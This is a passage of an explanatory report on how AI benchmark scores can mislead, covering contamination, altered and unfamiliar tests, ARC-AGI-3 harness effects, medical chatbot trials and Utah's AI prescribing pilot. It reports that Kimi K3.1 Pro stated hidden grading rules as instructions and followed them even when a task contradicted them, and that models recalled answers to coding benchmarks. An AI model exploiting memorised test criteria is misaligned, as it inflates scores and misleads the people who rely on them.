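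The other reason was that models had been trained on some of the answers. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about each task, in up to 15 turns, to find out what they had memorised. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the original fix or details of the problem for some tasks. GPT-5 had been given the answers and could have revealed them, so a second model checked the strongest cases for this. The exercise shows that all three models had been trained on some of the tasks, but not how many.

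The faulty tests gave an advantage to models that remembered the original fix, because those models also remembered the arbitrary names that the tests required. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, its reasoning mentioned a parameter called "edit_only", which the hidden tests required but the description did not. Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the best score had risen in the previous six months.

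OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, after its checks found fewer and milder signs of contamination there, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of the 731 public tasks in which about 30% were judged broken. AI agents with a human supervisor identified 200 broken tasks, and software engineers identified 249. Some of these tasks had tests that were too strict, while others had tests that an incomplete fix could pass.

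The top score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 200 tasks are broken, the sound ones make up only 72.6% of the total, so at least about 7.7 points of the best model's score must have come from broken tasks. Using the engineers' count of broken tasks, the figure is at least 14 points. The model may have guessed what the tests wanted, remembered it or benefited from lax tests, and the score doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

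### Altered tasks and hidden rules

In October 2026 Gavin Lo and Justin Lo released MaxxBench, which makes small changes to 89 tasks from another coding benchmark, DeepSWE. A changed task might require lowercase filenames, for example, and the tests change to match. A model that understands the original task should be able to adapt. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports the results when its authors ran both versions:

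| Model | Original tasks | Altered tasks | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.8% | 62.5% | 13.3 points |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 83.8% | 68.0% | 15.8 points |

An extra requirement can make a task harder for everyone, so these drops in score don't measure overfitting alone. Testing experienced programmers on both versions would show how much harder the altered tasks are. The drops still show that scores on the original tasks overstate how well these models handle small changes.

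The evidence about Kimi K3.1 Pro is more direct. In the Terminal-Bench benchmark, models complete tasks through a computer's command line, and hidden tests grade the results. R40 Research reported in November that in 23.3% of its attempts, the model stated rules from those hidden tests as if they were part of its instructions, while its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did. When R40 edited a task file to contradict one of the rules, Kimi K3.1 Pro still followed the old rule. A user could have the same problem if a request resembled a familiar test but differed in one important detail.

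The GAIR team repeated the experiment on Terminal-Bench 4.0, using an automatic judge to look for hidden rules that appeared in neither the instructions nor earlier tool output. Kimi K3.1 Pro stated such rules while working on nine of 63 tasks, compared with one for Kimi K3. When the team asked the models to list their instructions and started the reply for them, Kimi K3.1 Pro included hidden rules in 34 of 66 tasks and Kimi K3 in six.

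One task was to harmonise a melody in the style of Bach. The instructions did not specify how high or low each voice could go, but Kimi K3.1 Pro listed all four ranges that the hidden tests checked. Choirs have conventional vocal ranges, so a model might guess some of these without having seen the test. The older model's results show roughly how often a model guesses such details, and the newer model gave them several times as often.

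Recall can also change the result. In a task on measuring radioactivity in food, Kimi K3.1 Pro considered an extra correction that it thought might be physically justified, but rejected it because of an instruction that did not exist. Its answer passed the hidden test.

### Whether real ability has risen too

Contamination doesn't explain all the progress. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base averaged 78.0 on the 20 benchmarks and lost only 1.5 points when the team marked its leaked items wrong. About a third of that loss came from WinoGrande, where the matches aren't evidence of leakage. Hy3-preview-Base lost 1.3 points from a higher starting score. A model can therefore do well on these tests without being able to recite them. Kimi K3.1 Pro completed 68% of the altered coding tasks, and ERNIE correctly answered half of the GPQA questions it did not recite.

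This evidence rules out recitation as the main source of DeepSeek's and Hy3's scores, but it doesn't rule out training on semantic duplicates. The probe only detects exact wording, so a model trained on thousands of reworded test problems could pass it. Nobody outside these companies can search their training data the way Spiesberger and colleagues searched Olmo 3's. But the researchers found that developers' standard filters remove few duplicates, so other models have probably trained on some too.

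Spiesberger and colleagues also discuss the more basic objection that shallow generalisation may be good enough if developers train models on nearly every kind of task that people bring to them. An accountant may not care whether a model understands tax in general if it handles the returns the firm receives. The researchers accept this, but reply that developers should then say that their tests resemble the training data. They also doubt that covering many known tasks is the same as coping with new ones, an ability that tests of unfamiliar reasoning such as ARC-AGI try to measure directly.

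The same paper warns against using its results to dismiss progress in AI. Part of a rise in scores may still reflect broader ability, even though contamination makes it hard to tell how much.

### What private, fresh and altered tests fix

Keeping a test private prevents its questions from entering training data. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes a benchmark built from code licensed from other businesses and not available on the public internet. The best system, Claude Fable 5.1 running in Claude Code, completed 38.8% of the work. However, the benchmark has only ten tasks, so success or failure on one task can move a score by ten points. Running each task many times reduces the effect of luck on the score but doesn't make the ten tasks more representative.

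Outsiders also can't check a private test for faults. OpenAI found the broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro by reading its public part, and similar ones in a secret test could go unnoticed. Al-Lawati and colleagues describe a compromise in which a trusted third party holds the questions and runs the evaluations, but they warn that this makes independent verification harder.

Fresh tests use questions written after a model's training ended, so the model can't have seen them. This works only until the questions spread and the next model trains on them. Scores on a new test also can't be compared directly with older results. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a coding benchmark released in October, has larger tasks and stricter grading than the previous version, and every model shown scored lower. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 54.6% to 45.5%, while SWE-2 fell from 50.0% to 23.9%. SWE-2 may have fitted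 the old test more closely, or it may cope less well with large tasks.

In altered tests such as MaxxBench, each new question is based on an original, so a model's scores on the two versions can be compared. These tests are good at exposing memorised answers and hidden rules. But an alteration can change the difficulty, and Al-Lawati and colleagues say that rewording a benchmark tends to make it less useful. A model trained on the same kind of problem may also do well on both versions if the changes are small.

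None of the three reliably detects shallow generalisation. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend reporting a second benchmark from the same field next to the main one. If a new model gains ten points on the first and none on the second, the gain is probably narrow. The model has to score well above chance on the second benchmark, which was not the case with TrueDetective. Even a clean test needs a scoring rule that doesn't reward guessing.

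Al-Lawati and colleagues propose publishing each question only as the internal numbers that a model computes when it reads the text. A model could use these numbers to write an answer, but developers could not easily train on them without the original words. Each model computes different numbers for the same text, so the method depends on translating them accurately from one model to another, and translation errors could lower a good model's score.

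Better records would help with existing benchmarks. The research group Epoch AI now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" on its results page, *SWE-bench Verified*. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that every leaderboard should have an audit trail that includes any audit results, the tests' unstated requirements, checks for leakage and a second score on the cleaner part of the benchmark. ERNIE scored 100% on HumanEval, but its second score would rest on six problems, too few to support any claim about how well it can program.

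## Performance on unfamiliar problems: ARC-AGI and altered reasoning tests

A benchmark can also guard against contamination by posing problems unlike any in the model's training data. The best-known attempt is ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests that the researcher François Chollet began in 2019 and the ARC Prize Foundation now runs. In March 2026 the leading models scored below 1% on its newest version, ARC-AGI-3, which consists of small video games without instructions. By November one model had scored 100%, but it scored 70.3% under a different setup.

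### Games without instructions

An ARC-AGI-3 game appears as a 64 by 64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and nothing changes between turns. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win, so the player has to work out the rules and guess the goal by experimenting. The first level is easy, and later levels combine the rules that earlier ones introduced.

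The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains why the designers treat the benchmark as a measure of generalisation. The games use no words, numbers or cultural symbols, only basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity. To check that two games were different enough, the designers asked whether one program could solve both while being less than half as long as two separate solutions. They published 25 games and kept 110 hidden, making the hidden ones harder and deliberately different in kind. A model therefore can't rely on memorised answers, and practice on the public games should help only a little.

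The score depends on how many moves the model needs. If a good human player finishes a level in $h$ moves and the model takes $a$, the model earns roughly

$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

with a small, capped bonus for beating the human. A model that takes 20 moves where the human took 10 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Later levels count for more. Only moves in the game count, so a model can think for as long as it likes between them.

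The foundation had ten members of the public try each game and kept only the games that at least two of them completed. This is why it can say that humans can solve 100% of the games, though a typical person would not finish them all. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

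### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

The table gives results on hidden games. In the standard setup, every company's model runs in the same minimal software. The adapted setup uses the memory features that the model's developer provides.

| 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
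| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The July scores come from The Decoder, the September ones from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the later ones from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. ARC Prize's *Results* also lists Fable 5.2 at 97.7% but does not name the setup.

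Before the launch, the foundation had expected models to need many more moves than people even when they solved a game. With the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the median human on 96% of levels. But the 99.9% run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 each, while the foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 per game completed.

Scores on ARC-AGI-2, the previous version, also rose. Each of its puzzles shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Chollet and colleagues reported in May 2025 that OpenAI's o3 scored 3%. By December 2025, ARC Prize had verified a score of 37.6% for Claude Opus 4.5, and in November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra reached 95.8%.

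At first, high scores on one version of ARC-AGI did not carry over to the next. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 but 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. Some cheaper models still show this gap. According to ARC Prize, the October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2 and 5.8% on ARC-AGI-3, and Inkling 2 Small, released in November, scored 81.7% and 2.6%. Someone choosing one of these models can't assume that it adapts to new situations as well as the leading models do.

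### What a model remembers between moves

The two setups differ mainly in memory. The standard software prompts the model for one move at a time. The model can leave itself visible notes, but the software discards the private reasoning behind each move. OpenAI examined GPT-5.6 Sol's games and found that the model had to work out the game again at every turn. The software also dropped the oldest messages once the history grew past 175,000 characters.

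OpenAI then turned on two settings that it uses in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. One keeps the reasoning, and the other summarises old material instead of deleting it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that its official scores exclude provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. ARC Prize now reports both kinds of result.

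Neither setting gives the model any information about the games, so the 100% is a real result for a model that can remember its own thinking. That score is also closer to what a Codex user gets. The standard score is better for comparing companies' models on equal terms, and Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra on it.

The harness, which is the software around a model, explains only part of GPT-6 Astra's improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol. The adapted setup added 37 points to Astra's score, but in the standard setup Astra still scored 55 points more than Sol had two months earlier. Comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% mixes the two effects. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, is therefore only partly right.

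### Practice or generalisation

Hidden games stop a model from reciting answers, but they don't stop a developer from training it on thousands of invented games of the same kind. The foundation believes something like this happened with its first two tests, whether or not developers intended it. Those tests represent each colour by a number. When the foundation gave Gemini 3 Deep Think a puzzle without telling it the colour code, the model still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta in its reasoning, as in ARC-AGI's code. Its training data evidently included a good deal of ARC-AGI material.

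Software written for particular games can also raise a score without making the model better at new ones. Early in the project, researchers built a harness around three public games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but stayed at 0% on another. In July, Zeng, Wang and colleagues reported 99% with Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Their harness makes the model write each game's rules as a program and test the program against what happens in the game. They used the public games, which are easier and which anyone can study. They also reran low-scoring games with Fable 5 and kept the better result. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% on hidden games is much stronger evidence of generalisation.

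Outsiders can't tell how much OpenAI, Google or Anthropic trained their models on similar games. If the companies did, the models' gains might not carry over to other tasks, as with the model that improved on unseen MuSR puzzles but not on a related test. I still expect practice at exploring unknown games to be more widely useful than a memorised answer, but we can't tell how widely from ARC-AGI-3 scores alone.

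The same caution applies to systems built for the test. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) describes a system based on an open-source Qwen model. The system scored 75.56% on the ARC-AGI-3 competition's public leaderboard, without internet access or training on the test games. Its agents kept files of confirmed rules and rejected guesses, and Frieder credits the result to many such choices together. The score measures the whole system, and the Qwen model might do far worse on its own.

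ARC Prize calls Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation, but points out that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

### The reversal curse

Several earlier studies also reported that language models fail when a familiar problem changes form. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that a model trained on "A is B" often could not answer when the question started from B. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son.

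Pfeiffer's name may be much rarer in the training data than Cruise's, which would make one question harder than the other. In a better test, the team fine-tuned models on invented facts, such as the name of a fictional composer's work, and the models still almost never answered in the reverse direction. This happens because next-token training raises the probability of B after A but does not directly raise the probability of A after B.

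The reversal curse applies to facts stored in a model's weights. The same study found that models could reverse a statement in the prompt, so the curse isn't good evidence that models can't infer "B is A" from "A is B". It still helps to explain odd gaps in what a model can recall, although there are ways to work around them. A developer can train on text in both directions, as Golovneva and colleagues did in 2024, and a chatbot with web search can look the answer up.

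### GSM-Symbolic

For *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 problems from the GSM8K arithmetic test into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Most models did somewhat worse on the new versions. In a harder variant, the team added a clause that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks kiwis over three days, and five of them are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but some models subtracted the five. Such clauses cut accuracy by up to 65%. The team suggested that models copy reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically.

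The evidence from changed numbers was weak for the best models. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. On a set of 100 problems, the score of a model that is right 90% of the time will vary by about three points either way by chance. Critics also noted that the templates often produced larger numbers than the originals, which makes the arithmetic harder. The irrelevant clauses had a much bigger effect, though a pupil who has learned that every number in a school problem matters might make the same mistake.

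The broad conclusion clearly no longer holds for later models. Faisal reports that the ARC Prize team pointed to OpenAI's proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations and to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Levent Alpöge working with Claude. The models could not have copied either proof from their training data. The altered coding tasks in MaxxBench still give some support to the narrower worry that a small change to a familiar task can make a model fail.

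### The Illusion of Thinking

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), another Apple team, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, tested reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They used puzzles whose difficulty they could raise step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The models did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy collapsed to zero as the puzzles grew. Close to that point they also began to reason less, although they had not reached their output limit.

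Alex Lawsen made two main objections in a reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which lists the model Claude Opus as co-author.

- Some of the river-crossing puzzles were impossible. With six or more pairs of travellers and a boat that holds three, no solution exists, so the study marked models wrong for failing to find one.
- The models had to write out every move. A tower of $n$ disks takes $2^n-1$ moves, which is 1,023 for ten disks and 32,767 for fifteen. When Lawsen asked for a short program that would print the moves instead, models could supply one for fifteen disks.

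Lawsen later described the reply as partly a joke and admitted errors in it, but the impossible puzzles were a real fault in the study. The output limit explains less, because at about ten tokens per move a 64,000-token limit rules out only towers of 13 disks or more, and the models were already failing at eight to ten.

Occasional mistakes could account for much of the rest. If a model gets each move right 99% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will solve a five-disk tower, which takes 31 moves, about 73% of the time. The chance falls to 8% for eight disks and about 0.003% for ten. A graph of these numbers looks like a sudden collapse, although the model is equally reliable at every step.

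Slips can't explain every failure, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make around a hundred correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but went wrong after about four in a river-crossing puzzle that needs only 11. The Apple team suggested that larger river-crossing puzzles are rare on the web. If so, this part of the result reflects unfamiliarity, and the reply doesn't refute it.

Poor generalisation to unfamiliar problems doesn't describe current models. GPT-6 Astra had to discover the rules of one ARC-AGI-3 game for itself, and it was still tracking its position 708 frames in. When ARC Prize let it run code, it wrote its own maze solver.

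### Rare programming languages

Sharma and Chopra (2026), in *EsoLang-Bench*, found a far larger gap between familiar and unfamiliar versions of the same task. They wrote 80 programming problems and asked five models to solve them in Python, JavaScript and five obscure languages. The obscure languages included Whitespace, in which only spaces, tabs and line breaks have meaning, and Shakespeare, in which a program reads like the script of a play. GitHub, the main public site for code, had about 685,000 projects tagged Python and 11 tagged Shakespeare.

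The best models solved all 80 problems in Python. The highest score in any obscure language was 11.2%, or nine problems, by GPT-5.4 in Befunge-98. It had the language's documentation and up to five attempts, and received the results of running its program after each one. No model solved any of the problems in Whitespace. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised accuracy by only 0.8 percentage points on average.

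The languages are rare, and their inventors also made them difficult on purpose. Brainfuck has only eight commands, so even a simple task needs a long, intricate program. A skilled Python programmer would struggle too, at least at first. The 89-point gap therefore reflects both unfamiliarity and difficulty. Sharma and Chopra cite a study of obscure languages closer to Python. In one of those languages, examples raised accuracy from 16.7% to 30.8%. Models seem to transfer their skill more easily when the new language resembles one they know.

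The results are already old. GPT-5.4 also scored 0.2% on ARC-AGI-3 in March, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the same standard setup six months later. That doesn't prove newer models can program in Whitespace, since the two tests measure different things. But citing the 11% as a limit of the models people use in December 2026 would require running the test again.

### Results with a date and a setup

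Explanations of why models fail can go out of date as quickly as their scores. Earlier in 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation studied 160 games played by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which both scored below 1%, as reported in The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. OpenAI then examined GPT-5.6 Sol and traced much of the newer model's confusion to the discarded reasoning. Two settings could partly fix this fault, which an evaluator who blamed only the model would have missed.

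An auditor who reports that a model can't do something should therefore give the exact version, the date, the tools and memory it had, and the limit on its output, and ideally keep the test ready to run on the next version. A report of a high score needs the same details. A firm that reads "100% on ARC-AGI-3" and then uses GPT-6.2 Astra through software that discards its reasoning is using something closer to the 70.3% system.

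Even the right setup doesn't guarantee useful work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. Mowshowitz's November review, *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), found that GPT-6.2 Astra could solve extremely hard problems but often misjudged what the user wanted. Many requests at work lack the definite winning condition that every ARC-AGI-3 game has.

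## Medical chatbots: exam scores and members of the public

A medical exam question contains all the information needed to answer it, but a person asking a chatbot about stomach pain has to work out which symptoms to mention. Language models now do very well in these exams. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* reports scores between 95.6% and 97.2% for GPT-5 and three other models on Japan's national medical exam. But in a randomised trial led by researchers at Oxford, people who used chatbots to assess medical scenarios chose the right level of care no more often than people who mostly searched the web, and were worse at naming a possible cause.

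### The Oxford trial

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, recruited 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024. Each participant read up to two of ten short scenarios, written as if the symptoms were their own. They were asked what care they needed, with five options ranging from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and which medical conditions had led them to that choice.

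Three doctors wrote the scenarios and revised them until they agreed on the right level of care. Four other doctors then listed the conditions that could explain each scenario, without knowing the intended answers. A participant's answer to the second question counted as correct if it named at least one condition on the combined list.

The team randomly assigned participants to four groups and collected 600 responses from each. Three groups used a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, the last of which searches the web before answering. The control group could use any source they normally would at home, and most often used a search engine or the National Health Service website. The team also gave the full scenarios and the same two questions directly to the models.

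| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using a chatbot (each group) | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. If a third of the chatbot users named one, then about 47% of the control group did. The groups did not clearly differ in how often they identified the right level of care. Of all 2,400 responses, 43% were right, compared with the 20% expected from random guessing. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

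The scoring rule may explain part of the gap in naming conditions, because a longer list is more likely to include a correct one, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. The level of care is a fairer comparison because it is a single choice, and the gap there was much smaller. The models alone chose the right level 56% of the time on average, and Llama 3's advantage over its users could have been due to chance. Someone who gave GPT-4o the whole scenario and followed its advice exactly would still have chosen the wrong level of care about a third of the time.

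### Where the right answer got lost

The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations with participants, compared with about 95% when given the full scenario. Participants included a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of their final answers. On average, the rate fell by about 26 percentage points before the chatbots made their suggestions, and by at least 34 more between those suggestions and the participants' answers.

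To explain the first loss, Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information the model needed. One person whose scenario described gallstones did not say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. In seven of these 16 conversations, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. Some people also asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which narrowed the model's responses.

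The second loss occurred because the chatbots suggested both correct and incorrect conditions, and users could not tell which were correct. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were correct. Of the conditions that users then listed, 38.7% were correct, only slightly more than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

The models also made mistakes. In two of the 30 conversations, a model answered correctly and then added wrong answers as the user gave more detail. Another model recommended calling an incomplete US phone number and then the Australian emergency number, although the trial took place in the UK.

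In the most serious example, two people described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, to GPT-4o. It told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Both had mentioned a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only the person who got the right advice had said that the headache came on suddenly. Sudden onset matters medically, and a doctor would have asked about it. The model's mistake was to give reassuring advice without asking, though Bean and colleagues present the case as inconsistency between similar messages.

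Memorised test questions can't explain the models' good results when tested alone, because the doctors wrote new scenarios for the trial. The models could handle an unfamiliar case when they had a complete description. They did worse with members of the public because of a distribution shift in the input, from a doctor's full account to the few lines that a user typed.

### Exams and simulated patients

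Bean and colleagues found little relation between the models' exam scores and how well people did using the models. They tested the models on 236 questions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams, choosing questions about the conditions in their scenarios. The models usually scored above 60%, roughly the pass mark for human candidates, but in several cases a model scored above 80% while its users' success rate was below 20%. Some exam scores rest on very few questions (only six for tinnitus), and chance variation in these would hide a weak relationship, but it can't account for gaps of 60 points.

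Simulated patients did much better than the human participants, though they seem closer to real use than exam questions are. The team had GPT-4o play the patient in 300 conversations, with instructions to use everyday language and add no symptoms. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time and chose the right level of care 57% of the time. They also varied far less than the human participants. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten simulated patients got the level of care right or all ten got it wrong.

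A simulation that overstates accuracy can still be useful if it predicts which scenarios people will find hard. This simulation did so only weakly when the task was to choose the level of care. When simulated patients scored ten points higher on a scenario, real participants scored two or three points higher. For naming conditions, there was no relationship between the two sets of scores. Simulations might be improved, for example by reproducing the omissions in real transcripts, but a developer would still need human results to check them against.

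### Exam questions without the right answer

Exam scores can also overstate how well a model can handle the exam itself. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct option in each of 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice in 68 of them. The team argued that a model that had worked out the answer from the medical facts should still reject the other options.

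All six models did worse on the altered questions:

| Model | Original | Altered | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 points |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 points |

The other three models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, fell by between 26 and 37 points.

Bedi and colleagues read this as a sign that the models rely on familiar patterns of answers. But the change may also make the questions harder, as with the altered arithmetic and coding tests. Instead of picking the option that fits best, a candidate has to rule out every other option, and a second-best treatment may still look reasonable. Doctors might lose marks too, but the study did not test any.

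Scores fell least for DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the only two reasoning models tested. Current models routinely reason at length, so their scores would probably fall less than Llama-3.3-70B's did. The exact size of each fall is uncertain because there were only 68 questions.

### Newer models

GPT-4o is very old by the standards of December 2026. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to do better on medical benchmarks, but were less sure that people using those models would do better. According to OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026), OpenAI has said that an earlier study of ChatGPT used an older version and that the company has since dealt with some of the concerns.

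In *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, Kopka, He and Feufel (2026) tested 22 ChatGPT models without human users. They gave each model 45 written cases, ten times each, and had it choose between emergency care, non-emergency care and self-care. The most accurate model, o1-mini, was right 74% of the time. Accuracy did not improve overall with newer models, although reasoning models got better at recognising cases that needed no professional care.

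In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT meant for health questions, on 60 written cases, each under 16 conditions. According to AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, it rated 52% of true emergencies as less urgent than they were and 65% of non-urgent cases as more urgent. It did well on the cases in between. Girish Nadkarni, one of the researchers, told OPB that it recognised textbook emergencies but often misjudged how long a patient could wait in more complicated cases.

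The 960 responses came from only 60 cases. If a quarter of those were emergencies, the 52% is based on about 15 cases, and a different 15 could give quite a different figure. OpenAI objected that the test did not represent how people use ChatGPT.

*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three models on questions about breathing problems. GPT-5.5, from April 2026, performed best. The models answered many questions accurately and safely, but they all underestimated urgency in some cases and made major safety errors, particularly in acute and high-risk situations.

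These tests suggest that a model's own judgement of urgency remained a weakness at least until GPT-5.5. They can't show whether people now benefit more from the advice, because no members of the public took part. Repeating the Oxford trial with a current model and a control group would test that directly.

### Letting the chatbot ask the questions

Ethan Goh, who leads a Stanford network that evaluates medical AI, pointed out in The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) that people may talk to a chatbot differently about their own health than about a made-up scenario. Someone in real pain can answer a question about it without rereading a description, but fear may make their answers less clear.

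*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) studied people with real symptoms. Between June 2025 and April 2026, the Google team let 13,917 Fitbit app users describe their symptoms to a chatbot built on Gemini 2.0 Flash, and randomly assigned each person to one of five versions. In one, the user led the conversation, as in an ordinary chatbot. In two others, the model worked through the questions that doctors learn to ask, such as when the problem began and how severe it is. In the last two, the model chose its own questions.

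In 517 cases, the participant had reported a diagnosis from a healthcare provider, and clinicians checked whether it was among the chatbot's top five suggestions. The chatbot included the diagnosis in 78% of cases when it asked the standard medical questions and 72% when it asked its own, a difference that could be due to chance. All four versions that asked questions did better than the user-led one, by about 28% on average.

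This result supports the Oxford team's explanation for the first loss, since the same model did better when it collected the missing information itself. Its accuracy was only somewhat lower outside the Fitbit app. According to an automated grader, the model's top five diagnoses included the reported one 72.6% of the time in a separate sample of 1,509 people from the US population, who had a different mix of illnesses, compared with 77.7% among Fitbit users.

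*SymptomAI* measured whether the chatbot's list was right, not what participants concluded from it or whether they sought the right care, so it did not test a remedy for the second loss. A list of five possible diagnoses also leaves the user with a harder choice than the Oxford participants had. The study had no group without AI. The chatbot's lists were more accurate than those of clinicians who read the same conversations, but those clinicians could not ask their own questions or examine anyone. Only 1,228 participants reported a diagnosis, so the accuracy for the other 91% is unknown.

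### Utah's acne pilot

A company can avoid both losses by giving the user less to do. In October 2026 Utah began a one-year pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to adults without an office visit. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the system uses facial images and structured clinical data and can select only from pre-approved treatment plans. The user doesn't have to decide which symptoms to type or which of several suggestions to believe. The pilot covers creams and other topical treatments, but not oral drugs or severe acne. Subscriptions start at $4.99 a month (Bruce, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026).

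Physicians check less as the pilot goes on:

- For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before the patient receives it.
- In the next stage, which covers 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them daily.
- After that, physicians review a sample each week.

From the second stage on, a physician can correct a bad prescription only after it has been issued. A day's delay in correction matters much less for an acne cream than for advice about chest pain, so acne is a sensible place to try this. The harder cases will be people whose rash is not acne.

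Nolla Health says licensed clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. At that rate, the first stage should produce up to four disagreements. If the clinicians saw each recommendation before forming their own view, automation bias may have raised the agreement rate.

Each stage produces evidence about whether the next is safe, so the design could tie the system's autonomy to its measured performance. But the stages in ASCO AI in Oncology's account depend on the number of patients, with no stated error rate that would keep the system from moving on. The number is also small, since even 100 prescriptions without a serious error would be compatible with a true rate of nearly 3%. A stricter design would set an acceptable error rate in advance and make the first stage long enough to test whether the system meets it.

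In May, before the acne pilot, the consumer group Public Citizen objected in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that staged designs make human review "episodic rather than continuous". That is true of the third stage, but continuous review is prone to automation bias. A weekly sample could therefore find more errors than a hurried check of every case, if the sample is large enough and the physician examines each case in it properly.

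In Utah's earlier pilot with the company Doctronic, an AI system renews existing prescriptions. About three months after the pilot began, a clinician still had to authorise every request, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic rated its system's disagreements with clinicians as carrying "minor-to-moderate risk" at most, while outside testers found weaknesses that someone could exploit deliberately. The office considered it too early for firm conclusions. Its update describes how serious the disagreements were but not how often they occurred or whether they became rarer. The state would need that information before letting the system renew prescriptions alone.

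## Safety training that improves the test but not wider behaviour

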